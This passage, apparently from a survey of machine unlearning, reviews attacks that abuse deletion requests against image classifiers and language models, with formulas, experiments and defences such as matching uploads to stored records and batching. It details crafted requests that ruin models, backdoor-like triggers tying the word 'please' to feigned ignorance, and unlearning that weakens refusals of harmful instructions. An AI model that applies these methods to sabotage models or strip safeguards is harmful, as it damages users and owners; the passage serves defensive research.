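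The proof shows that a definition of unlearning can't protect the people whose data remains if perfect retraining satisfies it, and perfect retraining satisfies most established definitions. The task is artificial, though, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary classifiers leak in this way.

Cohen and colleagues propose instead that an observer should be able to simulate everything the owner publishes after the deletions from only the first published result and the deleted records. Publishing an updated sum meets this requirement, because anyone who knows a deleted number can subtract it, but recomputing the exact median does not. If the owner adds noise to the first sum for privacy and afterward only subtracts the deleted numbers, the remaining people stay protected and the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions.

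Meeting this requirement can mean giving up retraining as the goal. For example, an owner who publishes the exact median once and then ignores every deletion request fully satisfies it. After k deletions, the published number is at most k places from the true median of the remaining data, even though the owner has unlearned nothing.

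## Requests to forget altered or invented records

If a requester asks an owner to forget a photograph that was never in the training set, retraining from scratch makes no difference, because there is nothing to leave out. SISA has nothing to retrain, since no shard contains the photograph. In a gradient-based update, however, the owner computes the gradient of the loss on whatever the requester uploads and adds it to the parameters, so the model changes even if it never trained on that data.

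Forgetting an invented record can badly distort a model, as the five-number example shows. The model is the average of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which is 2. If someone asks the owner to forget a 100 that was never in the data, the gradient is 2 − 100 = −98. A first-order update with τ = 0.25, the value that removes the 10 correctly, then moves the model from 2 to −22.5.

Definitions of unlearning assume that the forget set is part of the training set, which excludes altered or invented records. A model's owner may be unable to check that assumption. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a developer who trains a model and hands it to a cloud service. The service keeps a test set but none of the training data, partly to protect the contributors' privacy. Contributors who want to withdraw upload the records to be forgotten, and the service has nothing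 to compare them with.

### Following gradients through the unlearning step

The attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* starts with a few genuine training images and changes their pixels, keeping the labels, so that unlearning them does as much damage as possible. In the white-box version the attacker can calculate which changes help. Suppose the owner takes one gradient-ascent step of size η on m images. If b is the gradient of the retain set's loss after that step, then changing the pixels of an image x raises the retain loss at the rate

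(η/m) · ∇ₓ [b · ∇ℓ(x, θ*)],

with b held fixed while taking the derivative. The bracket contains the kind of inner product that a selection attacker uses to rank genuine records. Here the attacker rewrites the record to improve its score. Standard software can compute the expression by differentiating through the unlearning update, and the attacker repeats the calculation for up to 5,000 rounds of small pixel changes.

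The black-box attacker can't differentiate through the model. They add a small random pattern Δ to the images, subtract the same pattern, and compare the retain loss g that results from unlearning each version. The estimated gradient is

½ · [g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] · Δ.

This version requires less knowledge of the model but a lot of cooperation from its owner. Each value of g is the loss of a model that has already unlearned a trial request, so the attacker needs the results of hundreds or thousands of trial requests, all starting from the same original model, which an ordinary prediction service wouldn't provide.

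The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and plain gradient ascent. After honest requests to forget 10 to 100 images, the model still classified 98% to 99% of the retain set correctly. The table shows how many percentage points lower that accuracy was after crafted requests of the same size:

| Images in the request | White-box | Planned on a substitute model | Black-box, from training images | Black-box, from CIFAR-100 images | Black-box, from random pixels |
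|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 39.0 | 30.7 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 65.3 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 3.6 | 11.9 | 8.6 | 20.9 |

The first three columns of results are averages over five starting sets, with the attack's settings tuned for the most damage. The paper does not specify whether the last two columns are averages or maxima.

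An attacker with white-box access can ruin the model by requesting the removal of ten altered images, or 0.02% of the training data. The strongest white-box attack reduced test accuracy to 3.6%, well below the 10% expected from random guessing, so the model had become systematically wrong. Most of the damage comes from altering the images. In the same paper's tests with genuine images, the worst of 3,000 random sets of ten left the model wrong on only 30.9% of the retain set.

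The other attacks weaken as the request grows. The decline in the black-box columns is probably because each random pattern tests only one direction of change, while the number of colour values rises from 30,720 in ten CIFAR-10 images to 307,200 in a hundred. Random pixels worked better as a starting point than real photographs, perhaps because the model fits noise badly and its gradients there are large. Requests made from random pixels would also be the easiest to spot.

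The published black-box results are inconsistent. The abstract of *Unlearn and Burn* gives a test accuracy of 8.5% on CIFAR-10, which would mean a fall of about 80 points, but in the detailed results for requests based on training images, test accuracy never fell by more than 38 points. The 38-point figure is safer to rely on.

On ImageNet, the white-box attack lowered retain accuracy by an average of 96.7 points with 100 images but only 32.0 with ten, and the results for ten varied widely. The black-box attack lowered it by an average of 69.0 points with ten images. An attacker who knows the parameters could also run the black-box search, so the 32.0-point drop understates the damage possible with white-box access.

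The attacker can also aim the damage at one class. In experiments targeting different CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy fell sharply on the chosen class and by less than 10 points on the others.

### A test that the protective variants could hardly pass

*Unlearn and Burn* also tests gradient ascent with each of the two usual protective terms: the retain loss and the penalty for departing from the original model's answers. Neither helped. On CIFAR-10, the largest fall at each of the four request sizes was 89 to 94 points with the retain loss and 92 to 94 with the penalty.

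However, these protective terms had little chance to work, because the owner took only one step for each request. The model is still the original when that step begins, so the penalty for departing from the original's answers is at its minimum and has zero gradient. The gradient of the ordinary retain loss is also small, because the model already classifies nearly every retained image correctly. All three methods therefore take almost the same step, which would also explain why requests designed for one of them caused falls of 91 to 94 points under the others. Splitting the update into several smaller steps would test the protective terms more fairly, because they could then respond to the damage.

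### How a small shift can reverse a model

*Unlearn and Burn* includes a theorem for a simple linear model in which the attack is easy to follow. Each of the n training records is a vector x of length about 1 with a label y of +1 or −1. Training multiplies each vector by its label and adds up the results to get the model h = Σ yx. The model predicts the sign of h · x. To forget a record, the owner subtracts its yx. If the record is a real, unaltered training record, this is exact unlearning, because the result is the same sum that training on the remaining records would have produced.

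The attacker shifts each record slightly along the model's own direction and submits

x′ = x + ε · y · h/‖h‖,

where ε is the size of the shift. The owner subtracts yx′. Since y² = 1, this equals yx + ε · h/‖h‖, so every shifted record also shortens the model by ε along its own direction. The records are nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes the length of h about √n. Once the attacker has submitted somewhat more than √n/ε records, the model has shrunk past zero and points the opposite way, and it misclassifies every record in the retain set. With 10,000 records and a shift of 0.5, that takes slightly more than 200 records, or 2% of the data. The attacker has to know h but needs nobody else's data.

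A proof that an algorithm unlearns exactly therefore doesn't protect against false requests, because it assumes that requests are genuine. The theorem's conditions also differ greatly from those of the experiments. It requires the number of features to exceed roughly the square of the number of records, whereas CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 images. The theorem also depends on the combined effect of many records. In the experiments, ten images were enough, and the owner averaged their gradients, so adding more images didn't make the step larger. *Unlearn and Burn* suggests that in a neural network, small changes to the pixels can produce much larger changes in the gradient.

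### Over-unlearning with ordinary queries

Hu and colleagues had already attacked unlearning services in 2023 with less access. Their attacker sees only the class probabilities the current model returns and does not need to observe a trial unlearning. They call the result over-unlearning, meaning that the altered request damages the model more than an unaltered request for the same records would. The unaltered request therefore serves as the baseline in every experiment.

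Hu and colleagues' simpler method blends each image with one from another class, so that forgetting an airplane with a faint cat in it also makes the model somewhat less accurate on cats. With 2,000 airplane images blended half and half, accuracy on CIFAR-10 cats was 8.1 points lower than after an honest request. With 400 images, the difference was 1.4 points. The method had no effect on CIFAR-100 or on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. A weaker blend had almost no effect on the birds, horses and ships of CIFAR-10.

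A more effective method, called pushing, moves each image toward the model's decision boundary. The attacker changes one colour value at a time, checks the model's output probabilities, and keeps the changes that lower its confidence. They then submit either the last version that the model classifies correctly or the first that it misclassifies. The altered images look almost the same as the originals, averaging about 0.97 on a standard similarity scale where identical images score 1. Pushing works because it turns easy records, whose small gradients would hardly change the model, into hard ones.

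Against a first-order update that overwrote the unlearned images with random noise, pushing had these effects on a VGG network:

| Request | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, honest | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 airplane images | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| 2,000 airplane images | 78.7% | 66.4% |

These results are for images that stayed on the correct side of the boundary, and crossing it made little difference here. Accuracy on airplanes alone fell from 87.8% before unlearning to 81.7% after the honest request for 400 images and to about 29.5% after the pushed one. With 2,000 images it fell to around 2%. Airplanes make up a tenth of the test images, so a 12-point fall in overall accuracy means that accuracy fell on other classes too.

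The attacker could also influence which mistakes the model made. Before unlearning, the model recognised 878 of the test airplanes. After a request to forget 2,000 unaltered images, it recognised 708 and classified five as cats. When the attacker altered the 2,000 images to push them toward the cat class without moving them across the boundary, the model recognised 26 and classified 378 as cats.

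Pushing was less effective in other settings. With 400 images from the bird, horse or ship class, it lowered overall accuracy by 2 to 5 points. On a ResNet, pushing 400 airplane images lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The effect looks even weaker on CIFAR-100, where overall accuracy fell by about half a point, but each class is only 1% of that test set. Of the 71 apples the model had recognised, it still recognised 54 after an honest request to forget 200 images, but only two after the attacker pushed the images toward the sweet pepper class.

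### Asking the owner to replace a record

An attacker can also ask for a correction instead of a deletion. In an attack published by Qian and colleagues in 2023, the requester claims that some training images contain noise or private details and supplies new versions, changed by at most 8 steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. The owner then updates the model as if it had trained on the new versions. The first-order method does this by adding the gradients of the old images and subtracting those of the new ones. The attacker uses gradient descent to tune the changes so that the updated model puts a chosen test image in a chosen wrong class.

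In the main test, the attacker tried to make the model classify five sets of bird images as dogs. When the attacker changed 6% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the attack succeeded in about 76% of attempts with first-order unlearning, 79% with UnrollSGD and 87% with the amnesiac method. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the first two methods. With the amnesiac method, noise succeeded in 36.5% of attempts when applied to 10% of the images, so part of that method's weakness does not depend on the attacker's skill. When the attacker planned the requests on a substitute network and changed 8% of the images, the attack succeeded in 43% to 93% of attempts, depending on the architectures of the two networks.

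The attack also worked against SISA, which ignores requests to forget invented records. Qian and colleagues divided 40% of CIFAR-10 into five shards and attacked three of them, just enough for a majority. The success rate was 75% with 6% of the images changed and 97.5% with 10%. The attack works because the replacement images stay in the training data, so the owner trains on them when retraining the affected shards, and would also do so in a full retraining. All the original data is genuine, so this counts as an altered-request attack, but once the owner accepts the new images it works like poisoning.

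Checking that the old images were in the training set doesn't help, because they were. The owner has to inspect the replacements as carefully as any new training data, or delete the old images without accepting replacements.

### An attack with flexible targets that does poison the data

Zhou and colleagues presented the Dynamic Delayed Poisoning Attack at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In their threat model, the attacker injects a malicious dataset during training and later has parts of it deleted. The attacker can choose a target after the model has been trained, but the attack is a form of delayed poisoning because it doesn't rely on the deletion request alone.

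The attacker prepares several groups of artificial records, each intended to pull the parameters in a different direction. They choose places where the loss is close to convex so that the effect of deleting a group is easier to predict. They also spread the directions as evenly and as far apart as possible. While all the groups are present, the model behaves normally. The attacker later picks a harmful set of parameters and asks for the deletion of the groups whose removal moves the model toward it. At that point they need to know the model's parameters, but not other people's data.

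On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, targeted attacks never succeeded before the deletions. After 5% of the data was unlearned at the attacker's request, the attacks succeeded 88% to 92% of the time across five unlearning methods, including 89.69% with SISA. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent the attack because the groups that the attacker doesn't delete remain in the training data. Checking the request doesn't prevent it either, because the attacker did submit the records listed in it.

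Zhou and colleagues also reran the over-unlearning attack and reported a success rate of 79.26% against SISA. An altered copy that was never in any shard can't affect SISA, so they presumably placed altered images in the training data first. If so, this is another result about poisoning, and the evidence that over-unlearning works without poisoning still comes from gradient-based updates and a fine-tuning method that relabels the uploaded images.

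### Why similarity checks turn honest people away

A check on requests would also guard against honest mistakes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, point out that people who ask a language model's owner to remove personal facts can't see which of those facts the model learned. They tested this with 20 of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. One request covered only facts the model had learned, and another added an equal number it had never seen. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the model's probability for correct answers about other authors had fallen from 0.995 to 0.658 with the accurate request and to 0.412 with the broader one. The broader request made the model forget the learned facts only slightly better. The gradients of the unseen facts overlapped far more with those of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

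The obvious check is to store a cryptographic hash of every training record, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and compare each request against these hashes. Jasiorski and colleagues say this safeguard would prevent requests to forget data outside the training set. It would stop every altered image described here, but Hu and colleagues object that it would also reject many honest requests. Someone may have uploaded a photograph as a PNG file and kept only a JPEG copy, or a website may have compressed the photograph during upload. Refusing such a request could put the owner in breach of erasure law. Hu and colleagues also worry that giving the hashes to a separate cloud service would let it find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

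Owners could instead accept any upload that is similar enough to a stored record. *Unlearn and Burn* tested six such checks on 100 CIFAR images. Four used perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image does. One used LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and one measured the distance between pixel values directly, which requires the full training images. The honest requests were the original images re-encoded as JPEGs at several quality levels, which loses some information even at the highest setting.

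Each check's score is the probability that it rates a malicious image as further from the original than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. When the attacker limited the total change, which made the attack slightly weaker, many scores fell well below 0.5. LPIPS, which had been highly effective, became the worst of the six checks.

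A score below 0.5 means the malicious images tended to be closer to the originals than the honest copies were. Any limit loose enough to accept most of the JPEGs would therefore accept even more of the attacks. The owner can't solve this by rejecting the closest images instead, because that would turn away people who still have the original file.

### Using the request only to find a stored record

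The owner can avoid the problem with the matching protocol from *Unlearn and Burn*, which finds the stored image closest to the upload and unlearns that image instead. The attacker's changes to the pixels therefore never reach the model. A JPEG copy and a maliciously altered copy are both likely to match the same original and lead to the same update, so the owner doesn't have to tell them apart.

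Matching an upload to a training record requires someone to keep the training data, which the cloud service described by Hu and colleagues doesn't do. There, the developer would have to do the matching or give contributors a record number to quote. The owner also needs to check who submitted the matched record. Every upload, even a picture of random pixels, has a nearest neighbour in the training data, so without that check a requester could have other people's records deleted by uploading images that resemble those records.

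With both checks in place, a deletion request can remove only genuine records that the requester contributed, so the attacker's only choice is which of those records to delete.

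## Attacks on language models through unlearning requests

It is hard for developers of large language models to match an upload to a stored record and confirm who contributed it. Someone who finds their home address in a chatbot's answers has usually never submitted anything to the developer, and the model may have learned the address from several web pages. They can name the information they want removed but not the training records it came from.

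Researchers therefore tend to assume that the requester supplies the text to be forgotten, as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) observes. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a service in which the user submits the texts and the developer chooses the algorithm. The developer may also filter the texts first or train the model further afterwards. A developer who expects text that matches no stored record has little reason to reject altered text, so altered-request attacks face fewer obstacles than they do with images.

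### No retrained model to compare with

Hardly anyone can retrain a large language model without the forget set for comparison. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use a common substitute. They fine-tune one copy of a public model on invented texts, some to be forgotten and some to be kept, and a second copy only on the texts to be kept. The second copy stands in for the retrained model. This works for facts added by fine-tuning, but it can't show what the model would know if particular documents had been missing from its original training data.

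*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods in use and finds none that produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. It also concludes that the standard benchmarks mostly test whether a model has stopped giving the information, not whether the information is gone. The attacks described below all target approximate methods, and none has the comparison with a retrained model that is available for image classifiers.

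Unlearning also damages knowledge that nobody asked to remove. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned a book called "Watermelon on the Moon". Asked in one prompt who wrote the book and where the Eiffel Tower is, it fails on both, although it still knows where the Eiffel Tower is. They explain that the model has learned to treat the book's title as a cue to act ignorant, which affects the whole prompt, rather than erasing the book. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* generated test questions about harmless topics, both close to the unlearned content and further away, and found gaps in knowledge that standard benchmarks had missed.

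### Requests that are wrong by accident

A badly specified request can do harm without any attacker. Kim and colleagues, whose test of facts the model had never learned came up earlier, also tested requests that leave something out. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors and then used gradient ascent to make it forget five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of a correct answer had changed as follows:

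| Facts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The five requested per author | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| The other five about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

Unlearning degraded the omitted facts only slightly more than facts about people unconnected to the request. A person who forgets to list a fact therefore gets little protection for it, while the model's information about everyone else becomes less reliable.

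In an altered-request attack, an attacker could deliberately make the opposite mistake and pad a request with facts the model never learned. In the earlier test, such padding did more damage to the model's knowledge of other authors. Kim and colleagues did not search for the most harmful padding, so their figures measure the damage from careless requests, and a deliberate attack might do more.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

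Chen and colleagues attack reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. The attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer with steps that support it, because a reader would notice if the steps still pointed to the right answer.

The main version is a selection attack, in which the attacker chooses genuine fine-tuning records to be unlearned. Chen and colleagues call it an "exact unlearning attack" because the records are unaltered, but all four unlearning methods they use are approximate.

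An attempt counts as a success only if the final answer is wrong and another language model, GPT-5-mini, rates the explanation as coherent with it. The attacker can't optimise this directly, because a count of successes has no gradient. For each target input x, the attacker instead composes a false explanation r′ that leads to a wrong answer y′, and looks for deletions that maximise

log p(r′, y′ | x) + λG,

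added up over the targets and computed with the unlearned model. The first term is the log-probability that the model writes exactly this explanation and answer.

The second term, G, is needed because the first spreads its effect over every word of a long explanation, so it only weakly affects the few words that decide which way the reasoning goes. G raises the probability of a small set of guiding words at each point in the explanation and lowers the probability of words that lead elsewhere. To make a model read a negative film review as positive, the guiding words might include "exciting" and "excellent". Chen and colleagues set λ to 1, then chose the records by matching gradients, much as in the attacks on image classifiers.

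They fine-tuned each reasoning model for five passes through the data and picked 20 inputs that it classified correctly as targets. The experiments covered several goals:

| Goal | Models | Data | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, coherent explanation | Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B, Skywork-OR1-7B | SST-2, film-review sentences labelled positive or negative | Gradient ascent |
| Right answer, damaged explanation | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B | Star-1, safety questions with worked reasoning | Several methods |
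| Failure to produce the target text | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | TOFU | Gradient ascent, RMU |

The other two unlearning methods both used gradient ascent, one with the ordinary training loss on retained data and the other with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. RMU instead disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget texts.

For the first goal, the attacker deleted 1% to 5% of the training records. In every comparison, deleting chosen records succeeded more often than deleting the same number at random, and the success rate rose with the number deleted. Chen and colleagues report these rates only in a graph. In one example, the model correctly classified a review as negative before the unlearning. Afterward it classified the review as positive, and its explanation cited the word "superior". In a failed attempt, the answer changed but the explanation still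 supported the old one.

An altered-request version of the attack appends 20 tokens (word fragments) to each record in the request. It consistently outperformed selection, presumably because the attacker can search for harmful text rather than choose only from existing records. In one test, when the request covered 5% of the data, it succeeded three times as often as appending random tokens to the same records.

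When the attack aimed to damage only the model's explanations, deleting 2% of the data reduced their overlap with the reference text by about 40% in one setting, and deleting 10% reduced it by about 70%. The final answers stayed as good as before, so an owner who checked only the answers would not have noticed the damage. The near-total loss of targeted answers mentioned earlier, compared with 38% for random deletions, came from a selection attack on Mistral-7B with RMU.

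The white-box results depend on an attacker who knows the model and all the training data, and can have any record deleted. A real contributor would have to find enough useful records among their own. The main test also used only two sentiment labels, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted.

In the black-box version, the attacker doesn't see the training data. They use a substitute model to choose posts from a separate Twitter collection, and the owner unlearns those posts from a model trained on film reviews. The posts were never in the training data, so this is an altered-request attack, and its results don't show that a selection attack can work without access to the training records. Requests planned on the Nemotron model scored 0.85 against Skywork-OR1-7B, and requests planned on Skywork-OR1-7B scored 0.94 against Nemotron. These scores are relative to the highest success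 rate in the comparison, so 0.94 does not mean that 94% of attempts succeeded.

### Damaging an entity that no request named

Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a model forget one entity by requesting the removal of others, which they call a proxy unlearning attack. The owner carries out the request properly and confirms that the requested entities are gone, but the model has also lost knowledge of a company, a medical term or a group of people that was not named in the request.

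The attack relies on superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so their representations overlap. An update that changes the representation of one concept can then change that of another, even if the two are barely related.

To find suitable proxies, the attacker inserts the target's name and each candidate's name into the same questions and records the model's activations at the name in each layer. The attacker rescales the activations so that directions common to all names no longer dominate, then measures the cosine similarity between target and candidate, which is 1 when two representations point the same way. A pair counts as overlapping if its similarity reaches 0.9 in at least one layer. The attacker discards candidates that overlap with the target in only a layer or two, because the overlap may be chance, and candidates that overlap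 with almost everything, because unlearning them would damage the whole model. The attacker then names the most similar of the remaining candidates in the unlearning request.

Li and colleagues drew the candidates from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The targets were general entities, medical terms and demographic groups. Another language model graded the answers about each entity from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average grade fell after gradient ascent:

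| Model | Targets | Target, chosen request | Target, random request | Requested entities, chosen request | Unrelated entities, chosen request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | General | 0.344 | 0.023 | 0.453 | 0.172 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Medical | 0.325 | 0.050 | 0.288 | 0.073 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Demographic groups | 0.569 | 0.060 | 0.405 | 0.093 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | General | 0.145 | 0.043 | 0.158 | 0.077 |
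| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medical | 0.242 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Demographic groups | 0.276 | 0.063 | 0.182 | 0.054 |

In four of the six rows, the model lost more knowledge of the targets than of the entities it was supposed to forget. Across all twelve settings, including those with NPO, the targets' grades fell by an average of 0.331 after a chosen request and 0.052 after a random one of the same size.

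The difference is large, but the comparison has a weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. They matched the two kinds of request by the number of entities, not by how thoroughly the model forgot them. If the random entities were harder to forget, that would also have made the random requests less damaging. The experiment also included only targets for which the search had found enough proxies, so it doesn't show that an attacker could damage any entity they chose. With 100,000 candidates, the search found a proxy for 1,069 medical terms and 86 demographic groups. With 10,000 candidates, it found one for 273 medical terms and 63 demographic groups.

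The evidence that superposition is the cause is also less clear than the evidence that the attack works. The representations of overlapping pairs had an average peak similarity of 0.991, yet their names shared few letter sequences and their meanings were only moderately similar, so a person reading the request would often not guess the target. But in a sample of 30 pairs, the similarity was almost perfect only when the names appeared alone. When they appeared in questions, it was 0.26, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The search clearly finds useful proxies, but such modest overlap in context may not fully explain why they work.

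An attacked model can fail obviously or give an answer that looks normal. When asked what Nintendo is, one attacked model repeated the word "known" over and over. When asked how to help a spammer present Nintendo as a medical technology company, it complied and cited the Wii Balance Board, whereas the original model had declined. Attacked models described other targets as unrelated films or software products, fluently enough that a user who didn't know the subject might believe them.

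An attacker who can't see inside the model can search for proxies on a smaller or larger model from the same family. Searching on Qwen-2.5-14B worked about as well against Qwen-2.5-7B as direct access, and slightly better in some settings. Searching on Qwen-2.5-3B was less effective, lowering the targets' grades by 0.090 to 0.168. The smallest drop, for medical terms with NPO, barely exceeded the 0.085 from random requests in the same setting.

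The proxy attack is closest to a selection attack, since the attacker plants nothing beforehand and only chooses which real entities to name. Unlike in a selection attack, the attacker doesn't need to have contributed any data, and the owner unlearns what the model knows about each entity instead of particular training records. This makes the attack easier to attempt if the owner lets people request the removal of entities they have no connection with. Erasure law wouldn't normally entitle someone to that, though a broad removal service might allow it.

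Li and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison. A model trained without the documents about the proxies would probably still identify Nintendo correctly, so most of the damage likely comes from the approximate update. The same damage can occur by accident if honest users request the unlearning of entities that overlap with an important one.

### Tying common words to forgetting

Ren and colleagues' altered-request attack makes a model respond as if it doesn't know the answer whenever a prompt contains an ordinary word such as "please". The attacker takes texts that the model learned and rewords about a third of them to include the chosen word. For example, "Who wrote this book?" might become "Could you please tell me who wrote this book?"

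Gradient ascent makes this possible because it treats every word in a forget text alike. For a text with words x₁, x₂ and so on, it minimises

Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which makes each word less likely given all the words before it. "Please" is part of that context for every word that follows it, so the model can come to treat it as a cue for forgetting, just like the title of the book. Training on retained texts counteracts this only if those texts contain the same word.

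Ren and colleagues had two models forget 10% of TOFU, then asked them about other invented authors, real authors and general facts. The scores below measure how much of the correct answer the model reproduced, averaged over five runs. "Refusal training" teaches the model to answer questions about the material it should forget with phrases like "I don't know".

| Model and method | With "please", honest request | With "please", altered request | Without, honest request | Without, altered request |
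|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.702 | 0.752 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, refusal training | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.549 | 0.574 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.573 | 0.584 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.499 | 0.515 |

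The honest request is a strong baseline because it covers the same facts and differs only in wording. Comparing the two requests shows that the inserted word caused nearly all the loss. The attack resembles a backdoor, except that its trigger is a word innocent users type all the time, and it makes the model useless to them.

A test without "please" would have missed the problem, and in most rows the attacked model would have scored slightly better on it. An owner who also tested polite prompts would have found the problem immediately, but would have had to guess which of many common words to try.

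The attack was weaker when the unlearning request was smaller. With a request covering 5% of TOFU instead of 10%, LLaMA's score with NPO on polite prompts fell only from 0.741 to 0.552. The larger request involved more training steps, which may explain the difference. Restricting the update to a small number of added parameters did not protect the model. Under this restriction, LLaMA with gradient ascent and a retain loss scored 0.093 on polite, ordinary questions and 0.354 on the facts it was meant to forget.

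Altered unlearning requests can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful instructions, as Song, Kim and colleagues showed in *Refusal Is Not an Option* at the 2025 USENIX Security conference. The effect appeared in two open models and, to a smaller extent, in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### Collapse under a stream of requests

An attacker may be able to damage a model without choosing or altering anything if the owner handles each unlearning request as it arrives. Xu and colleagues applied common unlearning methods to up to 300 requests in sequence, using invented personal details, copyrighted-style texts and harmful statements. Unlearning the whole set at once with gradient ascent did little damage to Llama-3-8B, but when requests were handled one after another, the model declined rapidly within about 25 requests.

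They scored each model by how closely its performance on the retained texts matched that of the copy trained only on those texts, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Model | Method | After 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO with a penalty for departing from a reference model | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
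| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO with a penalty for departing from a reference model | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

After 300 requests with gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B scored 24% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. Its score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 59% to 0%. With plain NPO, it still scored 58% on MMLU and 51% on the mathematics test, so these scores barely reflected how badly it now handled the retained texts.

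Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to overlap between requests. Texts about different people share many common words and phrases, and each update makes the model even less likely to produce them. Unstable updates and gradual parameter drift also contribute. Splitting a request can therefore increase the damage from gradient ascent, unlike with amnesiac unlearning.

A hostile user could exploit this by sending many requests in a short time, which Xu and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack, where someone overwhelms a service with traffic. If the user asks to delete genuine training records, this is a selection attack, although the number and timing of the deletions matter more than which records the attacker picks. The experiments used ordinary requests and did not search for a harmful order or combination, so a steady flow of requests from honest users could do the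 same damage.

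## Defences, and how exposed real systems are

Every record in a selection attack is genuine, so the model's owner has almost nothing to detect. The request is harmful only in its effect on the model, which the owner can't see without at least a trial update. Arazzi and colleagues believe no defence can fully prevent an attack whose forget set is free of poison, but they don't prove this, and their own attack leaves poisoned training images that a defence could find.

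Refusing the request is also difficult. The GDPR lets an owner refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the owner has to demonstrate that they are. Coordination between requesters isn't proof of bad intent. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance novelists who vote to withdraw all their books from a language model, and compare such requests to a "data strike", in which people withhold data to put pressure on a company. An owner who blocked every coordinated request would also block these people.

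### Before the update

The simplest precaution is to limit how much of the training data comes from any one person. Unlike a cap on deletions, this doesn't restrict anyone's right to erasure, because nobody has a right to have their data used for training. The weakest attacker in the backdoor experiments of Liu and colleagues held 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a limit of 0.1% per contributor, or 50 images, that attacker would need 100 accounts to have as many records to choose from. The limit therefore works only if the owner can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

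A small share can still be dangerous if the owner averages the gradients in each request, as *Unlearn and Burn* showed with harmful requests of ten images.

Owners can also collect requests and process them together, so that nobody can adjust later requests after seeing the effect of earlier ones. The GDPR normally gives an owner a month to tell a requester what action it has taken, which may leave enough time for regular batches. Cianfarani and Cohen analyse how much requesters gain from seeing the effect of earlier requests and from knowing the training data.

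In the simplest case, the data come from two groups that each make up half the population. A model labels a group correctly if it has trained on at least one record from that group, and otherwise guesses. The requester can delete about half of all the records, so the attack works only if the chosen group is small enough to remove completely. A requester who knows the training data picks the smaller group and succeeds three quarters of the time, while one who doesn't has to guess which group is smaller and succeeds half the time. Knowing the data therefore makes the expected damage 1.5 times as large.

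Seeing the updates doesn't help either requester in this case. With three groups, seeing the updates can let a requester who doesn't know the data do at least 6.4% more damage. A requester who knows all the data still gains nothing, because they can work out the best deletions in advance.

Batching is therefore most useful against attackers who know little. The requester who re-ranked the images after each round badly damaged even a retrained model. But that requester knew the whole training set, and could in principle have simulated the rounds privately and submitted the same deletions as one batch.

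Batching can also harm honest people. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Bob checks a model before its final release and finds that it doesn't reveal his personal information, so he doesn't request deletion. The owner then unlearns other people's data, and the released model does reveal Bob's information. With continuous updates, he could still have asked for deletion.

Batches also mix hostile requests with ordinary ones. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest this could strengthen an attack or stabilise the model, but didn't test it. The backdoor attack still worked when mixed with many random deletions.

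### Naming a subject instead of supplying text

The owner of a language model can stop requesters from choosing the text to be forgotten. *From Anchors to Supervision* describes one such method, MAGE, in which the requester supplies only a name, plus a short description if the name is ambiguous. The owner asks the model about that person many times and counts how often each related item appears in the answers. The owner then keeps the items that recur often enough and asks the model about each of them in connection with the person, to build a network of associations.

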